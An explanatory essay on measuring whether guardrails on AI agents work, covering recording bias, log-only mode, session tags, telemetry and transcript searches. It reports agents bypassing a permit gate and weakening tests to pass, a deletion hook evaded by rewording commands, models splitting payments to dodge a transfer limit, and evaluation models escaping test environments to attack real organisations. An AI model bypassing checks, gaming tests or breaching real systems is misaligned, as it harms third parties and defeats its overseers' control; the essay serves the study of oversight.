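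The guardrail also blocked four attempts in those 81 sessions, which the lab takes as proof that it is "load-bearing". The blocks are better evidence than the absence of recorded failures, since they show that the guardrail did intervene. But four blocks in 81 sessions is a rate of 4.9%, about seven times the earlier recorded rate. If the nine events (five failures and four blocks) were independent and equally likely to fall in any of the 771 sessions, the chance of four or more falling in the last 81 would be about 1%. So either how often the agent made attempts or how many of them were recorded probably changed too.

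A change in recording is a likely candidate, because the two counts came from different places. Completed failures reached the audit only if someone noticed them and wrote them down, whereas the guardrail logged its blocks automatically. Before the guardrail, every attempt succeeded, so the recorded rate was o × a × s. Afterwards, if the guardrail logs every block, the rate of logged blocks is o × a × b. If the agent's behaviour stayed the same, then

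blocks per session after ÷ recorded failures per session before = b / s

With a ratio of 6.8 and a stop rate of at most 1, *s* is at most about 15%. That would mean the earlier sessions contained about 34 failures, 29 of which left no record. The ratio could also be high because the agent started using email more in the last weeks, or because the guardrail blocked some harmless requests that nobody would have called failures.

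All of this depends on the four blocks being independent events. If the agent made two attempts in each of two sessions, there were only two independent events after the guardrail, and the chance of such an uneven split rises to about 16%. If it made all four in one session, the chance is about 49%, and the split needs no explanation. Logging the session in which each block occurred would show how many independent events there were.

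The four blocks are also weak evidence about what the guardrail misses. Even if they were independent, stopping four out of four would be compatible with a miss rate as high as 53%. A missed attempt would be recorded only if someone noticed it, just as before the guardrail.

The lab also concludes that a blocking hook combined with a memory rule works better than a memory rule alone. The combination resolved the one failure mode it was used on, and memory rules alone resolved one out of three. If the guardrails had made no difference and two of these four failure modes had stopped by chance, the one with the hook would have been among them half the time. Another failure mode, which had a blocking hook, a memory rule and a change of settings, remained unresolved.

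### When installation creates the record

By contrast, the recorded rate for the bloomnet guardrail against destroying databases rose from zero before installation to 0.052 per session afterwards, or about one event every 19 sessions. Gutierrez Public Lab calls this the "smoke detector paradox" and argues that the guardrail revealed a failure that nobody had been measuring, although the rates alone would suggest that it made the problem much worse.

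Statisticians call this a change in ascertainment, meaning a change in how cases are found. The same thing happens when a country starts screening for a cancer. Recorded diagnoses rise because the test finds tumours that people already had, but deaths from the cancer don't rise with them. Some of those tumours would never have caused symptoms, so a case that screening finds is not equivalent to one that sends a patient to a doctor.

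The lab is right that the jump doesn't show the guardrail causing harm, but it also treats the high rate as evidence that the guardrail is working, which doesn't follow. If the agent had been destroying databases at the new rate all along, 200 earlier sessions would have contained about ten destroyed databases, but the developer's notes recorded none. Losing ten databases that matter would be hard to miss. Perhaps the databases were disposable test copies, the agent had only recently begun to work with databases, or the guardrail was blocking harmless commands that resembled destructive ones. The guardrail is worth keeping if the agent has started to threaten real data, but it's a nuisance if most of the blocks are false alarms.

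Someone could find out by reading the blocked commands, since there would be only about five per hundred sessions. It also helps to log how many commands the guardrail checked, including those it allowed. The Odisha malaria plan similarly tracks the number of blood specimens examined as well as the number of cases, so that an increase in testing isn't mistaken for an increase in disease.

### Guardrails that follow a bad month

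People tend to install a guardrail soon after something has gone wrong. Gutierrez Public Lab admits it chose its guardrails by "whatever burned us last". This habit makes even useless guardrails look effective. A run of incidents is partly bad luck, so the next period will on average have fewer, whether or not the guardrail works. Campbell thought this effect, called regression to the mean, was probably the most common form of self-deception in evaluating reforms.

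Suppose a team tracks 150 failure modes, each of which happens at random and independently, once a month on average. Whenever one happens three or more times in a month, the team installs a guardrail that does nothing. The team will install about 12 guardrails in the first month by chance alone. Those 12 failure modes will average 3.3 incidents each in that month and one each in the next, an apparent reduction of 70%. Four or five of them will have no incidents in the second month, and the team could report a 100% reduction for each.

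A long baseline reduces the effect of a bad month but doesn't remove the bias. If the fifth Gmail failure prompted the guardrail, the earlier period ended because a failure had just happened. The standard correction excludes that failure and its session, which lowers the earlier rate to 4 in 689, or 0.58%, and raises the chance of 81 sessions without a failure from 55% to 62%. The correction is larger when there is less history. If a team installs a guardrail at the first failure, the corrected estimate of the earlier rate is zero, which leaves nothing to compare with.

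Campbell advised administrators to work on chronic problems instead of momentary extremes, or to wait a year or two after a bad year before acting. Few teams would wait that long after losing a database, but they can still count failures for a while after deciding to build the guardrail and use that count as the baseline, since those sessions weren't chosen because of a bad month.

### Blocks and failures prevented

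Meta's engineers were more careful with their own before-and-after comparison. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that tests changes to a recommendation system by replaying recorded user requests. Some of the resulting calls reach live services, so a faulty change can crash machines that real users depend on. Three guardrails limit the damage. One sends calls to isolated copies of a service, another confines calls to a small group of machines, and the third cancels an experiment when a live service shows signs of trouble.

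The engineers introduced these guardrails gradually, so they divided the data into three periods. About 46% of the experiments came before the rollout, 8% during it and 46% after it. Separating the middle period kept experiments with partial protection out of the before-and-after comparison. Because the periods before and after the rollout had equal shares of the experiments, a drop in testing couldn't explain a drop in damage. Faults continued during the 81 days of follow-up, but no lost resources were recorded. Nadgowda and colleagues report only that they saw the damage contained, and don't claim that the guardrails made faults any rarer. Their caution seems right, partly because the comparison leaves out any fault whose record has no value for lost resources.

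The same study shows how much repeated events can inflate a count. Over 60 days, 39% of the crashes on one group of machines came in bursts. When the engineers counted crashes on the same task within ten minutes of each other as one episode, bursts made up 11% of episodes. The engineers declined to estimate how many machines the second guardrail had saved, because their telemetry couldn't show how many would have failed without it.

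Counting blocks doesn't show how many failures would occur without the guardrail. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave language models the tools of a simulated bank, with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a ban on splitting payments to get around it. The software blocked forbidden transfers in one setting, and recorded them but let them go through in the other. On tasks that required some arithmetic first, Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases with blocking on, and completed one in 41% of cases with blocking off.

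If both figures are right, a team that counted every case with a block as a prevented violation would claim 82 per hundred, when only 41 per hundred would have happened without the guardrail. Yu and colleagues draw a different conclusion, that outcomes alone understate how often a model tries to break the rules because a guardrail can hide the attempts. That is true of guardrails in general, but the 41% was measured with the guardrail off, so blocking can't explain why it is lower than 82%.

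The figures may not support even that, because the gap between the two rates could come from the choice of denominator. The study's 1,500 runs work out at 50 for each combination of model, task type and setting, but the paper gives a sample of 100 for this pair of rates. If 41 of the 50 runs in each setting broke the rules, then 82 of the 100 runs with tools did so, and 41 of the 100 ended in a completed violation. The model would then have broken the rules equally often in both settings, and the two percentages alone can't rule this out. The study also covers only one simulated domain and assumes that the software detects every forbidden transfer.

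### Running the guardrail in log-only mode first

The setting that recorded forbidden transfers without stopping them is an example of log-only mode, also called shadow mode. The guardrail checks every action and records what it would have blocked, but lets everything through. After enough sessions to establish a baseline, the team turns blocking on without changing the detection rule.

The same rule then records attempts in both periods. If it recognises 70% of attempts both before and after the switch, log *s* doesn't change, and a step in the number of sessions with a recorded attempt reflects a change in the agent's behaviour or its tasks. If the bloomnet database guardrail had started this way, its 5.2% would have appeared before any blocking began, and nobody would have needed to explain a jump from zero. People can also read the would-be blocks and remove false alarms before they interrupt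 anyone's work. The log-only period begins after the decision to install a guardrail, so the baseline excludes the bad month that prompted that decision.

Log-only mode doesn't show how many failures get past the guardrail once blocking is on. The guardrail then stops every attempt it recognises and logs nothing about the rest, so its record of completed failures drops to zero even if some still happen. Suppose an agent deletes data without permission in 60 of 1,000 log-only sessions, and the guardrail recognises 45 of these deletions. The team turns on blocking, and when the agent makes the same attempts in the next 1,000 sessions, the guardrail blocks 45 and misses 15. In 9 of the 45 blocked sessions, the agent deletes the data another way that the guardrail doesn't recognise. Completed deletions in the guardrail's log fall from 45 to 0, a 100% reduction, but actual deletions fall from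 60 to 24, so the guardrail is 60% effective. Counting the 24 requires a record that doesn't depend on the guardrail, such as the database's own list of dropped tables.

In an example from Yu and colleagues, the model was asked to move $2,000 while blocking was off. It made two transfers of $1,000, which broke the ban on splitting payments. A log-only guardrail that checked only the size of each transfer would have recorded nothing.

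Blocking can also change how many attempts the agent makes. In log-only mode an attempt succeeds and the agent moves on, but a blocked agent may retry, which raises the count. Counting sessions with at least one attempt, instead of individual attempts, avoids most of this inflation, but it doesn't help if blocking makes the agent more cautious or people more trusting. As in any before-and-after comparison, a new model that arrives in the same week as blocking would also confound the result.

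Collecting the baseline also means letting real failures happen. That may be acceptable for a badly formatted file or an email sent to a colleague by mistake. At the Gmail guardrail's earlier recorded rate, a team would need about 690 sessions to record five failures, without blocking any of them. For destructive actions, the team can run the log-only period on copies of its data, though the agent may have fewer opportunities for such actions there than in real work. If an agent can delete the only copy of a company's customer records, the company should turn on blocking immediately and do without the baseline.

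## What to log, and what session tags can establish

Two of the doubts about the bloomnet audit arise because nobody logged the relevant fields. A session identifier would have shown whether the four Gmail blocks were separate events, and each database's name would have shown whether it was a disposable test copy. Only a few kinds of records are needed for a single failure mode, and each kind makes a particular quantity in the chain measurable.

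| Record | What it makes measurable |
|---|---|
| Session start and end | *n*, the number of sessions, and which logs break off early |
| Opportunity, such as a credential that can delete the database | *o* |
| Attempt, whether or not anything stopped it | *a* |
| Guardrail decision on every action it checks | *b*, for the attempts it checks |
| Final outcome, from a source other than the guardrail or the agent | *p*, and what the guardrail missed |
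| Versions of the model, the agent software and the guardrail | Which sessions describe the same system |
| A regular signal from the logger | Coverage, one factor of *s* |

Counting sessions takes some care. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring usage*, Claude Code's session counter goes up when someone starts a session, resumes an old one, or opens a dashboard that isn't a working session. Clearing the conversation creates a new session identifier, although the program keeps running. A team can choose any sensible unit as long as it keeps to it, because *n* is the denominator of every rate. It also needs to know when each session ended, because otherwise a log that stopped a minute before a deletion looks the same as the log of a session with no deletion.

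A team should record each opportunity before the agent acts, based on facts such as which credentials the agent holds. If the team instead counts an opportunity whenever the agent accesses the database, a guardrail that makes the agent more cautious would reduce both opportunities and failures, and the failure rate per opportunity might not change. In Claude Code, administrators can set an environment variable that attaches custom labels to every metric and event. The script that issues a database credential could set a label such as db_write=yes at the same time.

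Attempts need to be logged even if they fail. Claude Code logs a tool's result only if the tool ran, so blocked attempts don't appear in the results. It logs the permission decision as a separate event, and a shared identifier links the two events. By default, neither event includes the command, so a rejected deletion and a rejected directory listing both appear as a rejected call to Bash, the command shell. This leaves *a* unknown until an administrator turns on detailed logging.

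The final outcome has to come from a record outside the guardrail, and someone should check that record after the session ends. If an agent schedules a cleanup job for midnight and the session closes at 6 p.m., the session's log won't show what the job deletes.

Version records are useful only if a version number always refers to the same rules. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps Uber's customer-facing agents to their intended jobs. Applying a set of rules in that system creates a fixed copy, so later edits to the draft don't change what a logged policy version refers to. The agent software's version matters too, because an upgrade can change how the same event is logged. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code logged a failed permission request as a refusal by the user, but it has since logged it as an automatic decision. A team that charts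 refusals could see a drop on the day it upgrades, even if nobody's behaviour has changed.

If a logger writes a short entry every minute, even when nothing happens, a team can tell a quiet hour from one when the logger wasn't running. Claude Code also numbers its events so that people can put them in order, and a gap in the numbers would suggest that some events were lost. Both signals help a team assess coverage, but they don't measure sensitivity, meaning whether a detector would recognise a deletion.

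### Three values instead of two

A session tag records what could have gone wrong in one session, which guardrails were active and what anyone checked. It needs three states for a failure: *seen*, *looked for and not seen*, and *not looked for*. An ordinary incident log can't distinguish the last two, because both leave no entry. Here is part of an invented tag for a session that ran from 09:02 to 10:47, with a complete log and version 7 of the guardrail's rules.

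| Failure mode | Opportunity | Guardrail | Attempt | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the production database | Yes (write credential) | Active | Seen, blocked | Looked for and not seen |
| Emails a stranger | Yes (Gmail access) | Not installed | Not looked for | Not looked for |
| Runs in an endless loop | Yes | Active | Looked for and not seen | Looked for and not seen |
| Weakens a test so that it passes | Yes (repository access) | Not installed | Seen | Seen |

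An incident log would have no entry for this session under either deleted databases or emails to strangers, so it would not show that someone had checked the database but not the emails.

The difference can be large. Suppose people saw a failure in 3 of 10,000 sessions, looked for it without seeing it in 297, and never looked in the other 9,700. A two-state log gives a rate of 0.03%. Among the 300 sessions someone examined, the rate is 1%. If those sessions were a random sample, there were probably about 100 failures in all. If people examined the sessions that already looked suspicious, the overall rate is lower than 1%, but the tags don't show by how much.

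A session should be tagged "looked for and not seen" for a failure mode only if a named detector ran to the end over a complete record of the session. Otherwise the tag should be "not looked for". Uber's guardrail, for instance, checks the customer's request and the agent's final reply but none of the actions in between. If an Uber agent could delete records, a session that passed this guardrail would still be tagged "not looked for" for record deletion.

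### Choosing the denominator

Suppose a coding agent has run for 10,000 sessions and nobody has recorded a deleted database. Tags show that the agent had write access to a database in 400 of those sessions, and that 250 of the 400 have complete logs. The rule of three gives a different upper limit on the deletion rate depending on whether the denominator is 10,000, 400 or 250.

| Denominator | Sessions | 95% upper limit |
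|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| Sessions with write access | 400 | 0.75% |
| Sessions with write access and complete logs | 250 | 1.2% |

The 0.03% figure is an upper limit on deletions per session across all sessions, and it holds only if the log would have recorded a deletion in every session where one could happen. That condition fails because 150 of the sessions with write access have gaps in their logs. The 1.2% figure is an upper limit on deletions per session with write access, and it is based only on the 250 such sessions with complete logs. If the detector finds only 80% of the deletions in complete logs, those 250 sessions count as 200 and the limit rises to 1.5%.

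If the 150 incomplete sessions resemble the 250 complete ones, the limit of 1.2% applies to all 400. That is about 5 deletions, or 0.05% of the 10,000 sessions.

The incomplete sessions may differ from the others, however, because a deletion can crash the machine that keeps the log or remove existing records. The cleanup script in *170 Incidents Later* deleted the records of earlier sessions. In the worst case, where all 150 incomplete sessions contained a deletion, the limit for sessions with write access is about 38%. Finding out why those logs are incomplete would do more to lower that figure than running thousands of new sessions without write access.

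Tags also make it possible to compare sessions with and without the guardrail. Suppose the guardrail was active in 180 of the 250 sessions and off in 70, with no failures in either group. The upper limits on the failure rate are then 1.7% and about 4%, and the outcomes give no sign that the guardrail helps. The blocks provide a little more evidence. Suppose the guardrail blocked an attempted deletion in 5 of the 180 sessions. If the agent attempts deletions as often without the guardrail, the other 70 sessions should have contained about two deletions, and the chance of none is about 14%. The agent may have been lucky, or some of the five blocks may have been false alarms.

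### What tags can and cannot establish

The example depends on exposure (who had write access) and coverage (whose logs are complete), and session tags can establish both. If every incident report includes a session identifier, the tags also show which protections were in place when the incident happened. This was unknown for most of the harms in *170 Incidents Later*.

Exposure tags, which mark the sessions where the failure was possible, prevent a common error in comparing sessions with and without the guardrail. Suppose a useless guardrail was active in 6,000 sessions, 100 of which had write access, and inactive in 4,000, 300 of which had write access. The agent deletes a database in 1% of sessions with write access, with or without the guardrail. That gives one deletion in 6,000 sessions with the guardrail and three in 4,000 without it, an apparent 78% reduction in the deletion rate.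 Counting only sessions with write access gives a rate of 1% in both groups. However, tags can make the groups comparable only on what someone tagged. If people switch the guardrail off for their hardest tasks and nobody tags difficulty, the groups will still differ in difficulty.

Finding a guardrail in the settings doesn't establish that it was active. Claude Code logs an event for each configured hook when a session starts, but Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes conditions under which a hook doesn't apply. Cloud sessions don't read a developer's personal settings file, so a hook defined there covers only sessions on the developer's own machine. Hooks also have filters that determine when they run. In one of the reference's examples, a hook meant to stop destructive deletions runs only on shell commands that start with "rm" and blocks only those containing "rm -rf". The hook runs on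 "rm -r -f" but returns no decision. It doesn't run, and so logs nothing, when the agent deletes the same files from a Python script.

When a set of hooks finishes, Claude Code logs how many blocked the action and how many failed without blocking. A hook that crashes in every session would look active in an inventory but stop nothing. Both counts cover every hook that ran on the same action, so a team with several hooks needs more detail to tell which one blocked or failed.

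A tag can't reveal a failure that no detector recognises. If the detector for deleted databases searches for the words "drop table" and the agent instead deletes the table's records one at a time, the failure will be wrongly tagged "looked for and not seen". The tag has no row for a failure mode that nobody has thought of.

The telemetry also omits events outside the logged system. Claude Code doesn't pass its telemetry settings to the programs it starts. If the agent runs a company's own data-migration tool, the telemetry includes the call to the tool, but a record of what the tool did to the data has to come from the tool's logs or the database's.

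### What current software records

OpenTelemetry is an open standard that lets different programs send records to the same monitoring tools. Its basic record is the span, a timed entry for one operation, and linked spans form a trace of a whole task. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a span for running an agent can carry a conversation identifier, the agent's version, the model's name and, if the team opts in, the text of the messages. These conventions have the status "Development", and OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* announces their move to a separate repository, so a team that builds its tags on these fields should expect some to change.

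For spans that record the creation of an agent, OpenTelemetry lists five attributes that can matter for sampling and so should be available when the span starts: the operation, provider, model, server address and server port. None of them describes the outcome, which isn't known yet, so a system that chooses which traces to keep at the start can't favour sessions that go wrong. If it keeps a random 1% of the 10,000 sessions, it will keep about four of the 400 with write access. If three of the 400 contained a deletion, the chance of keeping at least one of them is about 3%.

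Keeping traces with errors after each session ends can miss unwanted deletions, because the software often doesn't treat them as errors. The database receives a valid command, drops the table and reports success. A better rule is to use exposure tags to keep every session with write access and 1% of the rest. This keeps 496 sessions, about 5% of the total, including every session in which the agent could have deleted a database. Anyone calculating rates across all sessions then has to count each session from the 1% sample a hundred times.

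Coding agents already log much of the information required for a session tag. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex CLI logs its approval policy and sandbox mode once per session and, for each tool call, the decision and whether it came from the configuration or the user. Claude Code also logs changes of permission mode, which matter when someone turns the checks off halfway through a session.

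Some newer formats cover guardrails directly. Microsoft has a guardrail span that belongs under the span of the operation it protects, so a reader can see which action the guardrail judged. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding* requires each finding to include a risk category and severity, but the policy's name, version and decision are optional. A valid finding may therefore not show which policy produced it.

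*0033 Observability*, a Kubernetes proposal, recommends a single span naming the rule that determined the outcome. Spans for other rules that ran are optional. The single span is enough to explain a block, but if two guardrails check a command and one blocks it, the log may not show that the other checked it too. The other guardrail's tag would then have to be "not looked for".

All this requires telemetry to be switched on. Cline, another coding agent, emits its task and hook events only when OpenTelemetry is enabled. In Claude Code, a project's settings can turn off a type of telemetry unless an administrator has locked it centrally. Some companies use a script to supply the login details for sending telemetry, and if that script fails, no telemetry from the session arrives until it works again. An independent count of sessions, such as one from the provider's bill, would reveal sessions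 that sent nothing.

### Why block rates are not error rates

A guardrail's own statistics are the easiest numbers to collect. Uber's system logs the decision, the agent, the policy version and the outcome for every interaction, and a dashboard can show each agent's allow and block rates. Pal and colleagues warn that these rates don't estimate how often the guardrail is wrong, because nobody has established which decisions were right.

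The arithmetic supports them. Let *q* be the share of requests that the guardrail should block, *m* the share of those that it lets through, and *f* the share of legitimate requests that it blocks. Then

block rate = q × (1 − m) + (1 − q) × f

Suppose 5% of requests are bad, and the guardrail lets through 2% of those and blocks 1% of legitimate requests. Its block rate is about 5.9%. A guardrail that lets through half of all bad requests, and also blocks 1% of legitimate ones, has about the same block rate if 10% of requests are bad. A rising block rate is also ambiguous, since customers may be making more bad requests or the guardrail may be blocking more legitimate ones.

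Uber rejects about 2.1% of prompts because they are too long, before the guardrail's model reads them. It tracks these rejections separately from blocks because they involve no judgement about content.

Agreement between two versions of a guardrail isn't evidence of accuracy either. Uber runs new rules in shadow mode and compares their decisions with those of the current rules. If the new rules miss some of the same failures as the current ones, the two versions will agree on those requests even though both are wrong. Pal and colleagues therefore use disagreements to choose which examples to investigate, and don't count them as errors.

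To measure error rates, Uber needs interactions where it is known whether the agent should have handled them. Some are written for this purpose. For real traffic, a stronger model makes that judgment without seeing the guardrail's decision. An independent review then settles the cases where the model and the guardrail disagree, and checks a sample of those where they agree to catch mistakes that both made.

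Pal and colleagues report that in production the guardrail blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate interactions and allows fewer than 2% of bad ones. They don't say how many reviewed interactions these figures are based on. By the rule of three, 150 bad interactions with no misses would be enough to support an upper limit of 2% on the miss rate. On the team's benchmark, the best set of rules blocked 3.6% of legitimate messages and allowed 4.7% of bad ones. The benchmark includes deliberately hard cases, which may explain the higher error rates.

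### How tags go wrong

The agent should not write its own tags. In *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes a gate he built for agents working on his live-music app. Each code change needed a permit file that stated its scope and risk and pointed to proof that it worked. Agents skipped, broke or bypassed the permit nine times, partly because one check ran only on copies of the code where someone had installed it. One update had a valid permit and passing tests but still turned every page of the app blank. The tests missed the crash because they checked the page while it was loading, and the crash came afterwards.

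This is one developer's experience, but the weakness would affect any tag the agent fills in. In such a tag, "looked for and not seen" means only that the agent wrote those words. A launcher script can record the credentials and the active guardrails, and a separate process can check the outcome, each writing to a file the agent can't edit. The checker also has to examine the right thing. One of Meiklejohn's checks read the files on the developer's machine instead of the files being sent to the shared repository.

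If people tag sessions only after trouble, the failure rate among tagged sessions will be far too high. Suppose 4 of the 400 sessions with write access contained a deletion. If the team later tags those 4 and 16 others that someone remembers as risky, the deletion rate among tagged sessions is 20%, when the true rate is 1%. Tagging each session when it starts avoids this.

A later stage can also overrule the detector without leaving a record. Teams add lists of permitted commands, confidence thresholds and exceptions to reduce false alarms. Suppose a detector flags 50 of 60 attempted deletions, and a list of permitted commands then lets 20 of them through. The detector's log implies a stop rate of 83%, but the guardrail stopped only 30 of 60, or 50%. A log of final decisions alone would give the right stop rate but would not show that the detector had flagged 20 of the 30 deletions that went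 ahead. The team needs to log each stage's verdict and the reason for any change.

In Claude Code's telemetry, the command in a decision event may differ from the one that ran, because a permission decision can rewrite a command before it runs. When Claude Code makes a decision without asking the user, the log records the source as "config", which could mean a project setting, a personal rule, company policy, the permission mode or a tool that counts as safe. Someone reading the log therefore can't distinguish a deliberate company rule from a developer's old exception.

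Detailed logs also take up space and put private data at risk. A log detailed enough to show whether an agent leaked customer data will usually contain some of that data, which could then leak from the log. Claude Code therefore leaves out prompts and commands by default. With detailed logging on, one of its fields cuts each value off at 512 characters, so a search of that field will miss a deletion near the end of a long script the agent wrote. Uber keeps identifiers and totals in its routine metrics, and keeps text only for a sample, with redaction, restricted access and a deletion date.

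Tags take little space. At 2 kilobytes per session, tags for 10,000 sessions fill 20 megabytes. If the full text averages 3 megabytes per session, it fills 30 gigabytes. A team could keep tags for years and text for weeks, but once it deletes a session's text, it can't update any of that session's tags that say "not looked for".

### The missing denominator in public databases

Public databases of AI incidents collect reports of harm from many companies and products, and almost none of them come with a count of how often the systems were used. Michael Santoro, a management professor who advises a project to classify such incidents, calls this the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance. If reports double in a year, Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, explains, the systems may be failing more often, people may be detecting or reporting more of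 the failures, or use may have doubled. In the notation used here,

number of reports = n × p × s

and a database contains only the product. If use tripled while reports doubled and *s* stayed the same, the failure rate fell by a third.

Santoro makes an exception for self-driving cars, because regulators can divide crashes by miles driven. For hiring software, he cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use systems that track job applicants, but nobody knows how many individual hiring decisions AI shapes. The number of companies is therefore not a useful denominator for unfair rejections, just as 10,000 sessions was not a useful one for deleted databases.

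Even when denominators exist, people have to choose which one to use. Santoro considers three for medical AI: all model outputs, all decisions in which a clinician responds to an output, and all patient encounters in which AI plays any part. Suppose a hospital stay involves 200 outputs and five such decisions, and one stay in 1,000 ends in harm. The harm rate is then 1 in 200,000 outputs, 1 in 5,000 decisions or 1 in 1,000 stays. A vendor and a patients' group could each quote a correct figure and seem to contradict each other. For coding agents, the choice is between commands, approvals and sessions.

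Reporting laws would mainly improve the count of harms. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues) lists what a reporting scheme must specify: which events to report, what information to include, who reports and by when, who receives the reports, and what penalties or protections apply. It proposes mandatory reports for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reports for lesser ones. That should raise *s* for severe harms, but reports of lesser harms would still depend on who chooses to send them.

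Gailmard and colleagues class these schemes as passive surveillance, meaning that the authority waits for reports to arrive. A duty to report doesn't capture failures that nobody noticed, and it could penalise careful companies. If two companies have the same failure rate and one logs 80% of its failures while the other logs 10%, the careful one will report eight times as many. A law that covers only completed harm also leaves out the attempts that guardrails blocked. Some reporting systems in other industries collect near misses, which for AI agents would be blocked attempts.

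In April 2026, Santoro expected the European Union's reporting duty to take effect that August and noted that states from New York to Colorado were adopting their own requirements. He found that none of these efforts had solved the denominator problem. An amending law has since postponed the EU's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), so some of the reporting he expected may start later.

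A regulator could require each company to report the number of sessions in which its system was able to cause the harm, and the number in which anyone checked whether it had. Companies that tag their sessions would already have both figures. Santoro adds that even a well-measured rate wouldn't show whether the AI caused the harms, because that requires comparing them with similar cases where nobody used it.

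## Searching stored records for failures nobody reported

A team that never tagged its sessions can sometimes still find out what happened in them. In a retrospective search, people define a failure and look for it in records kept for another purpose. This can change a session from "not looked for" to "seen" or "looked for and not seen" months after it ended, as long as the records survive and the failure would have left a trace in them. Comparing the results with the incident log shows how many failures the log missed, which gives an estimate of the recording probability *s*.

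Hospital staff keep a chart for every patient they treat and are separately asked to report anything that goes wrong, so reviewers can search the charts for injuries that nobody reported. Classen and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured*, compared three methods on the same 795 patient records from three large American hospitals. Voluntary reports had captured 4 injuries caused by medical care. An automated check of the codes that hospitals assign at discharge found 35, and a review of the charts found 354.

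The reviewers looked for triggers rather than reading every page. Triggers are clues that often accompany an injury, such as an order for a drug that reverses an opioid overdose. When the reviewers found one, they read the notes around it to see whether care had harmed the patient, and a doctor checked their conclusion. A trigger can be a false alarm, but the search for triggers only has to narrow down what people read closely.

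If all 354 injuries were real, voluntary reporting had an *s* of at most 1.1%. The true figure was probably lower, because chart review misses injuries that nobody wrote down.

The inspector general of the US health department found a higher figure in a national sample, where hospitals' reporting systems had captured about 14% of injuries. Doctors had already identified the injuries in the charts of patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, who left hospital in October 2008. For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), investigators asked the hospitals whether their reporting systems contained those injuries. Staff had not thought of about three-fifths of all the injuries as reportable, and about a quarter were of kinds they usually reported but had not reported this time. A follow-up in 2025, covering patients from October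 2018, found that hospitals had captured about half.

Much of the gap therefore came from people who saw an injury but did not class it as an incident, the third factor in *s*. Similarly, someone who watches a coding agent overwrite a file may restore the file and carry on without thinking of the overwrite as a reportable failure.

At these values of *s*, an empty log is weaker evidence that injuries are rare. If a ward has 500 admissions and no reported injuries, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.6% on the injury rate, assuming every injury is reported. The limit rises to 4.3% if *s* is 14%, and to about 53% if *s* is 1.1%.

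### Anthropic's two searches

Developers of AI agents often keep transcripts of what a model read, wrote and did during a run, usually so that someone can score the run or debug the software. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a search of 6,390 transcripts from its own safety tests. The institute looked for refusals, faulty tools and distinctive ways in which the models failed. If the tools didn't work during a run, the model may have had no opportunity to do harm, so this kind of search can also correct the denominator of the failure rate, which should count only runs where harm was possible.

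Anthropic carried out much larger searches in 2026. It regularly tests its models on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Before July, Anthropic had recorded no incidents of a model getting into a real organisation's systems during such an exercise. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began reviewing its own transcripts two days later.

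Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access. By the second day, the search had found three incidents in six runs. In four of those runs, Claude attacked the same company. In each incident, Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that built the exercises, had known about the misconfiguration.

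Anthropic notified the three affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed the incidents. PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, had detected part of one incident and automatically removed a malicious package that a model had uploaded, after fifteen systems had installed it. The removal limited the damage, but Anthropic did not learn of the incident until the search.

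In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that its first search had missed. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes the gap to having relied on an AI agent for the first search because there were so many transcripts and it was under pressure to disclose quickly. Reading the original 141,006 runs more carefully would not have uncovered the incident, because it occurred in a run outside that set.

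On 2 September, a week before Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, questioned the scope of the search in a letter to the company. The letter said Anthropic had not fully answered which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, or whether it could now affirm that the first three incidents were the only ones.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including non-cyber evaluations, training environments and the logs of agents started by other agents. Like the hospital reviewers, it worked in two stages. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

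People could not have done the second stage themselves. Reading 9.2 million transcripts at five minutes each would take about 767,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 380 people. Even an automated reviewer that wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in 10,000 would produce about 920 false alarms along with the few real cases. Raising the threshold for what counts as serious reduces that number but makes the reviewer more likely to miss a real case. Anthropic's conclusion covers only cases at least as serious as the four, so it doesn't rule out less serious ones.

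### What the counts support

Six runs in 141,006 is about 4.3 per 100,000. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval around that rate would be 1.6 to 9.3 per 100,000. But four of the six were attempts at the same exercise that ended at the same company. Counting those four as one incident leaves three incidents, or 2.1 per 100,000, with an interval of 0.4 to 6.2.

The four known incidents may amount to fewer than three independent observations. All came from exercises that one partner, Irregular, had built, and depended on an internet connection that should have been closed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats them as one problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four separate failures. On that reading, the 141,006 runs provide a good deal of evidence about how often the problem caused harm in Irregular's exercises but very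 little about how often it would in another partner's. To estimate how often partners leave a connection open, someone would need to check many partners' environments rather than do more runs in the same ones.

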